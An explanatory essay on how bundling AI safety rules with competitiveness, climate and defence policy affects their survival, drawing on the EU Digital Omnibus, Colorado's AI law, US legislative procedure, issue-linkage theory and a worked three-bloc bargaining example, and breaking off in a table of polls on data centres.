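# How bundling AI safety rules with industrial, climate and security policy affects which rules survive

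## What counts as a safety rule, a bundle and a rule that survives

The European Union's 2024 AI Act was due to impose duties on the makers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that sorts job applications, from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU regulation came into force and postponed the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI that is part of a product.

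Governments usually decide on AI safety rules in the same text, vote or political bargain as plans for economic growth, energy supply or defence. It is unclear whether this bundling helps the rules become law or weakens them, and people who want stricter rules disagree about it. Some would attach a safety rule to any bill likely to pass, while others expect the bill's main sponsors to end up deciding what the rule says.

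A safety provision is any rule, binding or voluntary, meant to reduce harm from AI systems, such as a duty to test a model, hire an auditor or report an incident, or a ban on a particular use. This definition covers both a ban on apps that undress people in photographs and precautions against a model that could help someone build a weapon. Some clauses matter to safety without being safety provisions. The main one in the United States is the preemption clause, which makes federal law override or block state law on the same matter. A single preemption clause can cancel a dozen state safety rules without mentioning any of them.

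A bundle joins two or more policy matters in one text or bargain, so that legislators decide them together. Political scientists call it issue linkage when agreement on one matter depends on agreement on another. They distinguish tactical linkage, made only for bargaining advantage, from substantive linkage, where the parties think they cannot handle one matter well without the other.

The size of a bundle depends on what one counts as part of it. An omnibus is one legislative package that changes many rules or laws at once. The July 2026 amendments in the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) change the AI Act and two other laws, on civil aviation and machinery, so on a strict reading they are hardly a bundle. But they began as part of a larger digital package that would also amend EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity, according to *EU agrees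 Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case. The AI clauses shared a programme and a purpose with the rest of that package, but not a final vote.

The AI Act has several layers of rules. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, it bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems include AI used in fields such as hiring, credit, policing and border control, and AI safety components in products. Companies must meet requirements on risk assessment, data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity before selling these systems. A lighter layer requires only that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, and the Act sets no rules for spam filters and most other software. Separate rules cover general-purpose models,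 the large models on which developers build many different products. Providers must supply information about these models and follow copyright rules. If a model may pose systemic risk because it is very capable or very widely used, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. This additional duty is the closest the Act comes to regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

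### Six outcomes

Between draft and final text a provision can meet one of six outcomes, and the omnibus supplies an example of each.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Kept | Providers that judge their own system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in an EU database, a duty that White & Case list as "reinstated" in the final deal. |
| Narrowed | The term "safety component" no longer covers AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance. |
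| Postponed | Generative AI systems already on sale got until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial. |
| Made voluntary | The Commission was to prescribe a template for plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale; it will now publish an optional one. |
| Removed | The Commission lost its power to approve codes of practice for general-purpose models by a formal legal act. |
| Added | A new ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. |

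Some changes don't fit neatly into the table's categories. The registration duty stayed, but the omnibus deleted two of the items that a provider must enter. The duty to ensure that staff understand AI became a duty to "take measures to support" their understanding, so the rule still covers the same subject but no longer requires a result. The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, but the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Whether that counts as a removal depends on what the Commission writes.

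Whether a rule appears weakened or tightened can depend on the baseline. Compared with the 2024 Act, the marking duty takes effect four months later for systems already on sale. But *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement announcing the member states' final vote, reports that the negotiators started from a six-month grace period and shortened it. The change is therefore a delay relative to the Act and a tightening relative to the negotiators' starting point. Both comparisons are worth making when a law amends another law.

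### Adoption and survival

A provision can also pass intact and fail afterwards, so anyone who scored it on the day of signing would count it as kept. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave companies that develop AI, or use it for important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and health care, a duty of care to prevent their systems from discriminating. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the advocacy group EPIC. The state then moved the starting date from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit against the law, the attorney general said that he would not enforce it that summer, Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty of care and takes effect in January 2027. The original law will therefore never apply,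 according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows that a rule can fail without being repealed. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

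A verdict on survival therefore needs a date. In December 2026 the EU's high-risk duties are in the statute book and bind nobody yet.

### The three agendas

Competitiveness is the agenda behind the omnibus. In late 2024, the EU's leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in response to reports on Europe's economy by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The Commission has since put forward ten omnibus packages on matters from farming to chemicals, according to the Council of the EU. In AI policy, supporters of this agenda want less reporting, lighter terms for small firms, legal certainty, and duties that start only when companies have the tools to comply. In the United States, they tend to demand preemption, which would replace separate state rules with one national rule or none. They need not oppose every safety provision, since a firm may well prefer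 a clear duty to a vague one.

Climate and energy policy affects AI through data centres. People worried about emissions want operators to report and limit their electricity and water use, while people worried about supply want power stations and grid connections built quickly enough to serve the data centres. These goals often conflict, and neither concerns what an AI system does once it is running. The overlap with safety is mostly in the policy instruments, since a permit or reporting duty for a large computing site could in principle include a safety condition too.

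Security agencies want their own side to adopt AI fast, rivals to get less of it, and the systems to work and resist attack. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe this mixture in the US defence act for fiscal 2026. Many of the act's AI provisions speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to write standards and frameworks for its own use of AI. In a July 2026 cybersecurity plan, the European Commission promises more capacity to evaluate AI models before they reach the market, a measure that safety advocates might also propose.

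### The procedures

In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on an identical text. They usually do so in trilogues, which are informal meetings of the three institutions. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 trilogues in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term. A member called the rapporteur leads Parliament's side, joined by colleagues from every political group that wishes to take part. Everyone works from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise. Negotiators can give way on one provision to gain on another. Parliament then votes on the result. Its members may still propose amendments, but passing one would send the text back for renegotiation with the Council, so it is risky to try to rescue a single clause at this stage.

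In the US, too, both the House and the Senate must pass an identical text. Most bills also need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Budget reconciliation, a fast procedure for tax and spending bills, limits debate time, so a simple majority can pass such bills. Senators soon began adding unrelated items to them. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd complained of 122 such items in one bill, and the Senate adopted what is now called the Byrd rule.

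Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six tests for whether a clause is "extraneous". The two that matter most for AI exclude clauses that change neither federal spending nor revenue, and clauses whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The rule applies only if a senator objects. The presiding officer then rules on the objection, with advice from the Senate parliamentarian, and if it succeeds, the clause is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Overriding the rule takes 60 votes. The Byrd rule can therefore remove individual clauses from a bundle, whereas a trilogue deal is mostly accepted or rejected as a whole.

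A plain duty on AI developers to test their models would probably fail the first test. Drafters can try to avoid this by tying the rule to federal money, because terms that determine how the government distributes funds can qualify as budgetary. In 2025, Senate Republicans did this with a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the House had passed as an outright prohibition, but they later dropped it (Kohler, 2025, *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*).

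The other common vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the model of a must-pass bill, which legislators feel bound to enact and therefore attach other clauses to. By fiscal 2025, Congress had passed one for 64 fiscal years in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has happened inside the act. How much AI law the act contains depends partly on how it is defined. Basumallik and colleagues find nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026, while ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, from a research group at Georgetown University, counts 37 AI-related sections.

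The House and the Senate write separate versions of the defence bill, and a conference committee drawn from both usually reconciles them. Grossman (2012), in *Tricameral Legislating*, showed that such committees increasingly add clauses that neither chamber passed and delete clauses that both did. The statement that accompanies the final defence bill lists the "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", so readers can trace which clauses were dropped.

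A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies without a vote in Congress, but only within the powers granted by the Constitution or existing statutes. A successor can cancel the order in a day, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a president can use one to direct federal lawyers to challenge the law in court.

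China's procedures leave less of a public record. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, which tend to be broad. Most of the detailed binding rules on AI are departmental measures, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI services. Agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China issue these, often jointly with other ministries, without a vote in the legislature. Five-year plans set economic goals and direct officials and money, so a plan can promote both AI development and AI safety without imposing a duty on any developer. Any such duty would come from a later law or measure.

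### The problem of inference

The ideal test of how a bundle affects a clause would have legislators consider the clause once in the package and once alone, with the same parties in power and the same firms lobbying. That almost never happens. Clauses also don't end up in bundles by chance. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, studied "hitchhikers", US bills that become law as provisions of other bills, and argue that limits on the agenda and on procedure explain much of why lawmakers choose this route. The Center for Effective Lawmaking reports that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. A clause that passes this way may have had enough support to pass alone and lacked only floor time, and one that fails may never have had a chance, so counting successes doesn't show what effect the bundle had.

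A weakened clause in a bundle is also not enough to show that bundling weakened it, since rules outside the bundle may have weakened too. Colorado's AI Act was a stand-alone law that covered only AI, and the state dismantled much of it in the same month that EU negotiators agreed to delay the EU's duties. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) treats both events, along with the Trump administration's drive for preemption, as signs of growing concern about overregulation. If that is right, the EU's duties might have been delayed even without a simplification package. The official reasons do not settle whether bundling mattered. The preamble of the omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities, while the Council's announcement of the same law cites European competitiveness, and both explanations could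 be true.

So each case needs a comparison, though every available one is imperfect. A clause can be compared with its own earlier form, with a similar clause that went through alone, or with other clauses in the same bundle. The last comparison is often the most useful, because the negotiators and the political moment are the same. The omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties also added the ban on sexual deepfakes, so competitiveness packages do not only weaken safety rules. The ban addressed a harm that voters could see, and it probably cost most firms little. Someone may also have accepted the delay in exchange for the ban. The written record may never show whether this happened. Del Monte quotes an EU court on the "absence of detailed and uniform minutes" of trilogues.

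## What issue-linkage theory predicts

Economists and political scientists have worked out when trades such as a delay for a ban make sense, who gains from them, and when they fail. They wrote mostly about treaties and legislative votes, long before anyone was drafting AI laws, but their work shows which details of a negotiation matter, such as who writes the last draft and what each side would have without a deal.

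### Why negotiators link issues

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, thought most of the well-publicised linkage proposals of the 1970s looked like exercises of power. A country that could dominate or veto the talks in one area tried to use that position in others. They added another motive, mutual interest, from the economic theory of exchange. Two governments may each want something the other could give up with little loss, yet fail to agree on either item alone because one of them would lose on each. Money could solve this, but governments seldom pay each other to sign agreements. A concession on another issue can then serve as a side payment, which is something of value that one party gives to win the other's consent.

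The exchange works only if the parties care about different things. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls a bargain more "offsetting" the more the parties differ in how they value the issues. If AI developers and safety advocates both care most about a single clause, say liability for harm, they have little to trade. Tollison and Willett also expected linkage to become harder to arrange as the number of parties and interests grows, so thirty sponsors may never agree on a package even if some version would suit them all.

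Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, explained linkage through knowledge rather than exchange. As negotiators learn more about causes and change their goals, they redefine the issues and reconsider which ones belong together. Substantive linkage depends on these shared beliefs, which may not last. Haas gives the example of nuclear energy. Experts largely agreed about it in the 1950s and 1960s, and the few dissenters had no part in making policy. By the time he wrote, American experts disagreed about both the facts and the goals.

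Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a link is substantive or tactical. In the 1970s the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, sought to stabilise the prices of many commodities together through a common fund. Rich and poor countries agreed on many of the economic arguments but still disagreed about whether the scheme should aim at equity or efficiency. The political scientist Robert Rothstein thought the linkage was essentially tactical, a way to hold a very mixed coalition together. Haas relied on Rothstein's account without fully endorsing that label.

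He also suggested checking the record of a negotiation for how the parties defined the items beforehand, whether they regrouped them under a larger heading during the talks, and whether everyone moved toward accepting one core idea. For an AI package, this means checking whether anyone had argued that the safety rule and the provision bundled with it belonged together before both appeared in one text.

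### Three blocs and three measures

This example of the bargaining uses an invented legislature with three blocs of equal size, any two of which can pass a bill. One bloc wants AI safety rules, another represents industry, and the third wants climate policy. They can adopt mandatory safety audits for AI developers (S), fast permits for industrial building (P), a clean-power programme (G), or some combination. The numbers are each bloc's gains or losses compared with passing nothing, and a bloc's payoff from a package is the sum of its payoffs from the parts.

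| Proposal | Safety bloc | Industry bloc | Climate bloc | Passes against no bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | +4 | −1 | −1 | No |
| P | −1 | +4 | −2 | No |
| G | 0 | −1 | +4 | No |
| S + P | +3 | +3 | −3 | Yes |
| Weak S + P | +0.5 | +3.8 | −2.2 | Yes |
| G + P | −1 | +3 | +2 | Yes |
| S + G | +4 | −2 | +3 | Yes |
| S + P + G | +3 | +2 | +1 | Yes |

If we leave clean power aside for now, audits and permits each fail by two blocs to one when voted on separately. Together they pass, because the safety and industry blocs each gain 3 from the package and can outvote the climate bloc. In this case the bundle causes the safety rule to be adopted, since audits had no majority of their own. The two blocs could instead have promised each other their votes on separate bills, but once the first bill passed, its sponsors could have broken their promise. Putting both measures in a single bill removes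 that risk, at least until the vote.

Suppose the industry bloc writes the final text, and the legislature must accept or reject the whole bill. The bloc replaces outside audits with a form that developers fill in themselves. The safety clause is now worth only 1.5 to the safety bloc, and each of the other blocs loses 0.2 from it instead of 1. The safety bloc still gains 0.5 compared with having no bill, so it votes yes. The industry bloc's gain rises from 3 to 3.8.

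This is wasteful even for the two partners together, since the safety bloc gives up 2.5 so that the industry bloc can gain 0.8. If the safety bloc had anything else worth more than 0.8 to industry, it could trade that for the strong clause. In this example it has only its vote, and industry knows the safety bloc would rather vote yes than end up with nothing.

How far the drafters can go depends on a simple condition. Let *s* be the value of the safety clause to its supporters, *p* the cost to them of the rest of the package, and *r* their reservation point, which is what they get if there is no deal. They accept if

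*s* − *p* > *r*.

Permits lower the safety bloc's payoff by 1, and the bloc will vote for any package that leaves its total payoff above 0, so adding any clause it values at slightly more than 1 is enough to secure its votes.

If some states have their own AI safety laws, worth 2 to the safety bloc, and a preemption clause in the bill would cancel them, the bloc keeps that 2 only if there is no deal. It therefore refuses the weak version, which would leave it with 0.5, and accepts the strong one, which would leave it with 3. To get its permits, the industry bloc now has to offer a clause worth more than 3. The safety bloc gets better terms because the state laws leave it better off without a deal.

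The safety bloc loses this advantage if the industry bloc finds another partner. When the industry bloc offers clean power to the climate bloc, G + P passes without the audits. The safety bloc ends up at −1, and if the bill still contains the preemption clause, it also loses the state laws. Those laws gave it leverage only while the bill could not pass without its votes.

An offer from a rival partner can be enough to weaken the safety clause. The industry bloc gets 3 from a deal with either partner at full strength, so a small concession would decide which deal it chooses. If the safety bloc expects G + P to pass otherwise, its alternative is −1 instead of 0, so it would prefer almost any audit clause. The climate bloc faces the same problem and may weaken its clean power policy to stay in the deal. The industry bloc can therefore run something like an auction in which each bidder offers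 to weaken its own policy.

### Why a winning package may not stay one

The safety bloc can respond by joining the climate bloc to pass audits and clean power, which gives them 4 and 3 respectively, more than either gets from its deal with industry. But the industry bloc can then offer the climate bloc clean power without audits, which would raise the climate bloc's result from 3 to 4 and cut industry's loss from 2 to 1. The safety bloc could then go back to industry with audits and permits, which both prefer to clean power alone, and the climate bloc would have good reason to offer audits and clean power again.

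Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, proved that the preferences that make vote trading possible are the same as those that produce a cyclical majority, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Audits and permits alone are enough to create such a cycle. S + P beats no bill, no bill beats S, and S beats S + P because the safety and climate blocs would both like to drop the permits. A package that depends on traded votes can therefore lose to another proposal if a member gets the chance to make one. Deadlines, adjournments and rules against amendments end the cycle in practice, which gives power to whoever controls them.

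Bargaining doesn't necessarily produce the best package for everyone. Passing all three measures would leave every bloc better off than passing no bill, with gains of 3, 2 and 1. But the safety and climate blocs can do better by dropping the permits, and the industry and climate blocs can do better by dropping the audits.

A vote trade benefits the traders but may harm everyone else, as S + P harms the climate bloc. Riker and Brams (1973) showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that if all members trade systematically, all of them can end up worse off, although they thought occasional trading was probably good for society. Suppose each pair of the three blocs makes a deal that gives each partner 1 and takes 3 from the outsider. Each bloc gains 2 from its own two deals but loses 3 from the deal between the others, so it finishes at −1. A bloc that refused to trade would do worse, because it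 would give up its gains and still lose 3 from the others' deal.

*The Paradox of Vote Trading* was partly an attempt to explain an old puzzle about American tariffs. In a 1935 book, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described how legislators meant to protect a few deserving industries and ended up protecting so many that the policy no longer made sense. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in a reply with the same title, found the paradox even under a unanimity rule, which gives every member a veto.

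A bundle can get an AI safety rule passed and still do more harm than good. For example, legislators might secure an audit clause by agreeing to permits, subsidies and exemptions that each seem minor but together do more harm than the audits prevent. Recording only whether the clause survived would leave out that harm.

### Adding issues and adding parties

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) describes most of the moves in the example in general form. It treats the list of issues and parties as something negotiators choose. Adding or removing an issue can give one side a gain at another's expense. It can also create, enlarge, shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every necessary party prefers to no deal. In the example, joining permits to audits created such a zone, while adding preemption to the weak package destroyed it because the safety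 bloc no longer had a reason to vote for the bill.

Adding parties can have the same effects. One of Sebenius's examples is the sale of a business whose future value is uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ². Let γ measure aversion to risk. The seller will accept no less than μ − γₛσ²/2. A buyer who is more averse to risk will pay at most μ − γ_bσ²/2, which is less, so they cannot agree on a price. But if *n* identical buyers share the business equally, together they can pay up to μ − γ_bσ²/(2*n*). A buyer three times as averse to risk as the seller would need at least three partners, or four buyers in all, for a sale to benefit both sides.

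A similar calculation may apply to a safety rule whose cost is hard to estimate. A firm that would resist the rule if it bore all the risk might accept it alongside a subsidy or an insurance pool, because others would then share the risk. This is a better reason for bundling than vote trading is, since the subsidy or pool makes the rule easier for the firm to accept both before and after the vote.

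Sebenius warned that complexity, transaction costs and unforeseen connections between issues can upset such calculations. Each added issue means more people to consult and more facts to check. A party that understands only part of the package may agree to something it would have rejected if it had been proposed separately.

### Whether linked governments keep their promises

Governments that sign an international agreement often have no court to enforce it, so they rely on threats to retaliate. Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, studied two governments that are repeatedly tempted to cheat on their agreements. Cheating brings a gain now and a loss later, when the other government retaliates. If the expected loss exceeds the gain, the difference is slack enforcement power, which can support cooperation on another issue.

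For example, cheating on a trade agreement might bring a gain of 2 and a punishment of 5, while cheating on an AI testing agreement might bring a gain of 4 and a punishment of 2. If the agreements are enforced separately, the trade agreement holds and the testing agreement fails. If a breach of either ends both, a government that cheats on both gains 6 and loses 7. Cheating on AI testing alone is even less attractive, because it gains 4 for the same loss of 7. Linking the agreements protects the testing agreement because the trade punishment exceeds the gain from cheating on trade by 3, which is more than the testing agreement's shortfall of 2.

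This simple addition works when the two issues are separable, so that the value of one does not depend on the other. Spagnolo found that linkage helps even more when they are substitutes and does harm when they are complements. The reason becomes clear if *V*(1,1) is the value to a government of having both agreements, *V*(1,0) and *V*(0,1) the values of having only one, and *V*(0,0) the value of having neither. Losing both together hurts more than the sum of the two separate losses if

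*V*(1,0) + *V*(0,1) > *V*(1,1) + *V*(0,0).

Substitutes satisfy this condition. Suppose two agreements are worth 10 to a government together, either one alone is worth 8, and having neither is worth 0. Losing one lowers the value by only 2, while losing both lowers it by 10, so a threat to end both is far stronger than two separate threats. With complements, either agreement alone might be worth only 2. Losing one then lowers the value by 8, and the government has only 2 left to lose if the other ends.

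Whether issues are complements affects which side payments a government should attach to an AI safety agreement. Advanced chips and the electricity to run them are complements, since neither is much use to a data centre without the other, so threatening to withhold both adds little to threatening to withhold one. Spagnolo suggests that governments may do better to delegate complementary issues to separate independent agencies whose objectives differ from the governments' own, because such agencies can make more credible threats.

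### When linkage is compulsory

In a setting like Spagnolo's, a government that is free to link issues can decline when linkage would hurt, but a requirement to negotiate them together removes that option. Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, distinguish linkage, which is the freedom to make agreements across several issues, from tie-in, a rule that forbids agreements on one issue alone. Their model has three identical countries that trade with one another and share the same pollution. Each country can join a trade agreement, an environmental agreement, both or neither, and can choose different partners for the two agreements.

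When imports matter a great deal, tie-in can keep countries cooperating. In one version of the model, each country's payoff is 0.722 if all three join both agreements. Without tie-in, one country can raise its payoff to 0.742 by leaving the environmental agreement, since it stays in the trade agreement and still benefits from the others' cleaner air. The other two get 0.697 each and cannot do better by retaliating, so the full agreement collapses. Under tie-in, a country that leaves the environmental agreement must also leave the trade agreement, which would reduce its payoff to 0.642, so it stays in both.

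The result reverses in a version where trade matters little. Full cooperation gives each country 0.907. A country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923 if the other two keep cooperating on pollution. Without the tie-in rule, those two would stop cooperating on pollution and keep their trade agreement, because this raises their payoff from 0.866 to 0.868. The country that left would then get only 0.859, so it does better by staying. Under the tie-in rule, the other two can end their cooperation on pollution only by giving up their trade agreement as well, which would reduce their payoff to 0.863. They therefore keep both agreements, and the country that left gets 0.923. Full cooperation, which would otherwise be stable, fails because the tie-in rule prevents members from threatening to end cooperation on pollution alone.

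Conconi and Perroni then tried 190 combinations of two parameters, the importance of imports and the way damage responds to emissions. In 37% of them, tie-in changed whether the full agreement held. It saved the agreement in more than sixty cases and broke it in about seven. These counts don't give the odds for real negotiations, because nobody knows how often governments face each combination. The results also depend on how the countries divide their gains. With another standard bargaining rule, or with side payments, tie-in made no difference in the version where it had rescued the agreement.

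Their more useful conclusion is that tie-in tends to help when the environmental problem is small compared with the gains from trade, and is more likely to obstruct agreement on a problem as large as climate change. In such cases, they prefer separate agreements with clauses that make them compatible, such as a trade rule that permits action against countries that break an environmental treaty. In a related paper, Conconi (2001) also considered the opposite rule, requiring governments to keep the issues apart. Separation can weaken punishment, but it can also help broad cooperation by making partial agreements harder to sustain.

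Whether AI safety counts as small or large in this sense depends on the rule. A common format for incident reports is a small burden compared with the value of market access, so a trade agreement could probably support it. Compulsory linkage looks much riskier for a binding limit on the training of frontier models, because a leading country might have to give up more than any trade partner could offer, and countries outside the agreement would benefit from the members' restraint.

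### Who chooses to bundle

The parties usually decide whether to link issues. Carraro and Marchiori (2003) ask in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* when players would vote for linkage before negotiations start, and warn that the answer is not obvious even where linkage could increase cooperation. If only audits and permits were available to link, the safety and industry blocs would vote to link them and the climate bloc would vote to keep them separate. The bundles we observe therefore tend to be those that a winning coalition expected to benefit from.

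Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, argue that when states disagree about the importance of two issues, only negative spillovers encourage them to put both under one international regime. A spillover is negative if cooperation on one issue makes it harder for states to achieve their aims on the other, and positive if it makes it easier. The conventional view was that both kinds encourage states to combine regimes. Johnson and Urpelainen test their argument on environmental regimes. A plausible explanation is that states can benefit from a positive spillover without sharing an institution, but need a say in the other regime to limit a negative one.

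If legislators behave in a similar way, strict pre-release testing is likely to end up in a competitiveness package, because it slows down products and the economics ministry will want to help write the requirement. Few people in that ministry would object to research on making models harder to steal, so it can proceed separately. Bundles would then contain an unusually large share of the safety rules that burden someone. Those rules would face pressure whether or not they were bundled, so simply comparing bundled with stand-alone rules would overstate the harm from bundling.

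### Five predictions

The models suggest five predictions that the drafting history of a law can support or contradict.

1. A safety clause should become weaker when the final drafters care mainly about its companion policy, and it should keep just enough value for its supporters to prefer the package to no deal. Successive drafts ought to show the change after those drafters take over. If clauses weaken just as much when their own supporters write the last version, control of the draft is not the explanation.

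2. Clauses should come out stronger when their supporters have a good alternative to the deal and enough votes to block it. Existing state laws can provide such an alternative, and so can a statute already in force, since its duties remain if an amendment fails. A weak clause that passes despite a strong reservation point would count against the theory, unless its supporters expected to lose the alternative anyway.

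3. A safety clause should shrink or disappear when the sponsors find the votes they need elsewhere. The sign to look for is a concession to another group at about the same time. If the sponsors drop the clause while they still need its supporters' votes, something other than a rival partner must explain it.

4. Substantive links should survive a change of coalition better than tactical ones, because at least some supporters of the companion policy want the safety rule to work. Tactical links should last only as long as the votes matter. To test this fairly, one has to classify the link from what people argued beforehand. Calling every surviving link substantive would make the prediction true by definition.

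5. Safety clauses that lack a majority of their own should fail more often where members can remove them singly. In the example, the industry and climate blocs would both vote to strike the audits from S + P, and the safety and climate blocs would both vote to strike the permits. A vote on the whole package protects both clauses, while a point of order or a later amending law exposes them.

The first and last predictions can conflict within one procedure. A vote on an unamendable text protects a clause from removal on the floor, but it also gives the final drafters more freedom to weaken the clause beforehand. The Byrd rule exposes individual clauses to removal but gives members a chance to reject a bad provision without losing the whole bill, so neither procedure is better for safety rules in general.

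### What the models leave out

The example assumes that all payoffs are fixed and known to everyone, and that each bloc acts as one person. Real blocs have factions, and voters watch some clauses much more closely than others. The industry bloc gains 0.8 by weakening the audits, so it would leave that clause alone if newspapers noticed and it lost more than 0.8 in public support. Public attention protects a ban on sexual deepfakes more easily than a definition in an annex on conformity assessment. But publicity can also prevent a bargain, because negotiators may find it harder to make concessions in public than in private.

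The value of a clause may also depend on work that nobody has done yet, such as writing a technical standard or hiring inspectors. Suppose the strong audit clause is worth 4 if the government carries it out and nothing if it doesn't, and call the chance that it does *q*. The safety bloc should then accept S + P only if 4*q* − 1 is greater than its reservation point. That requires a chance above one in four if the bloc has no state laws to lose, and above three in four if the bill would cancel state laws worth 2. Two blocs can also agree because their expectations differ. If the safety bloc counts on strict inspectors and the industry bloc on lenient ones, at least one of them will be disappointed later.

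Timing makes enforcement harder still. Conconi and Perroni assume that agreements are binding, and the same assumption underlies the example. But fast permits may take effect on signing, while audits start two years later. By then the industry bloc has its permits, and both it and the climate bloc would gain 1 from repealing the audits. The safety bloc has already cast the vote it traded. It could have protected itself by asking for both measures to start together, or for the permits to lapse if the audits did not begin on time.

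## The case for joining safety rules to a wider agenda

In the three-bloc example, audits had to be paired with another policy because only one bloc wanted them. Advocates who think AI safety is in the same position disagree about what to pair it with. Some would build a popular coalition with people who are angry about power bills, jobs and data centres. Others would write safety into a government's plan for growth or national security, so that powerful ministries have a reason to keep the rules.

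### A popular coalition

Few people turn out for frontier safety alone. Transformer's essay *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which argues for a coalition from the safety side, reports that a rally against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. It also cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI campaign groups, claims to have raised $140 million, and Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with constituencies that have power of their own.

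McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres "symptoms". He thinks the underlying problem is that a set of investors and executives are gathering enormous power with nobody to restrain them, and that people who fear losing control of AI are worried about the same thing. If he is right, the issues are linked in substance, because a rule that made AI companies answerable to the public would serve both the people worried about the symptoms and those worried about losing control.

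Critics of the technology industry want a similar coalition for other reasons. In a June 2025 roadmap, the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that talk of existential risk is often disconnected from people's daily lives and that data centres are a better subject to organise around. Complaints about water and electricity reach rural voters, and free-market groups dislike data centres' tax breaks as much as progressive groups do. AI Now still wants rules for AI itself. Its *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* says such rules go "hand in hand" with rules for data centres, because a well-regulated site can still run technology that harms people.

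In an article for The Guardian, Saul Levin and Astra Taylor, an organiser who co-founded the Debt Collective, defend a moratorium (a temporary ban) on new data centres. Taylor explained their reasoning in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. She argued that democratic control of AI requires leverage, and that ordinary citizens have neither millions of dollars to spend on politicians nor a direct line to the president. But they can obstruct construction, and data centres give them local "chokepoints" where they can do so. Taylor said in The New Republic's *Transcript* that she doesn't think data centres are inherently bad. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) also presents a moratorium as a way to force concessions in pursuit of democratic control of AI.

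This leverage works by making industry worse off without a deal. In the three-bloc example, industry loses 1 from audits and gets 0 if nothing passes, so it would not accept audits alone. But if it were already losing 3 from a moratorium, it would gain 2 by accepting audits in return for permission to build.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, call opposition to data centers "just a starting point". They also want states to regulate AI, governments to tax AI computation, and a publicly controlled alternative to the companies' systems. They are not frontier-safety advocates, and they regard the fight over "AI safety" between campaign groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI as mostly marketing, since both companies profit from the idea that their products are dangerously powerful. A safety advocate who joined this coalition would find support for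 state AI laws but much less interest in superintelligence.

The argument for a popular coalition has five premises:

1. Frontier safety alone moves too few voters to produce strong rules.
2. Data centres, power bills and jobs move many more.
3. Blocking construction costs AI companies enough that they would make concessions to end it.
4. The people doing the blocking will ask for AI rules among those concessions.
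5. The coalition can keep supporters from both parties.

### What Americans told pollsters about data centres

The second premise has the most evidence. National surveys on it include Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) collects results from the November midterm elections.

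| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US adults, 2–18 March 2026 | Building data centres for AI in their local area | 71% |
| University of Virginia | More than 3,200 US adults | Whether they would "favor or oppose" a new data centre in their local area to support AI | 65% |
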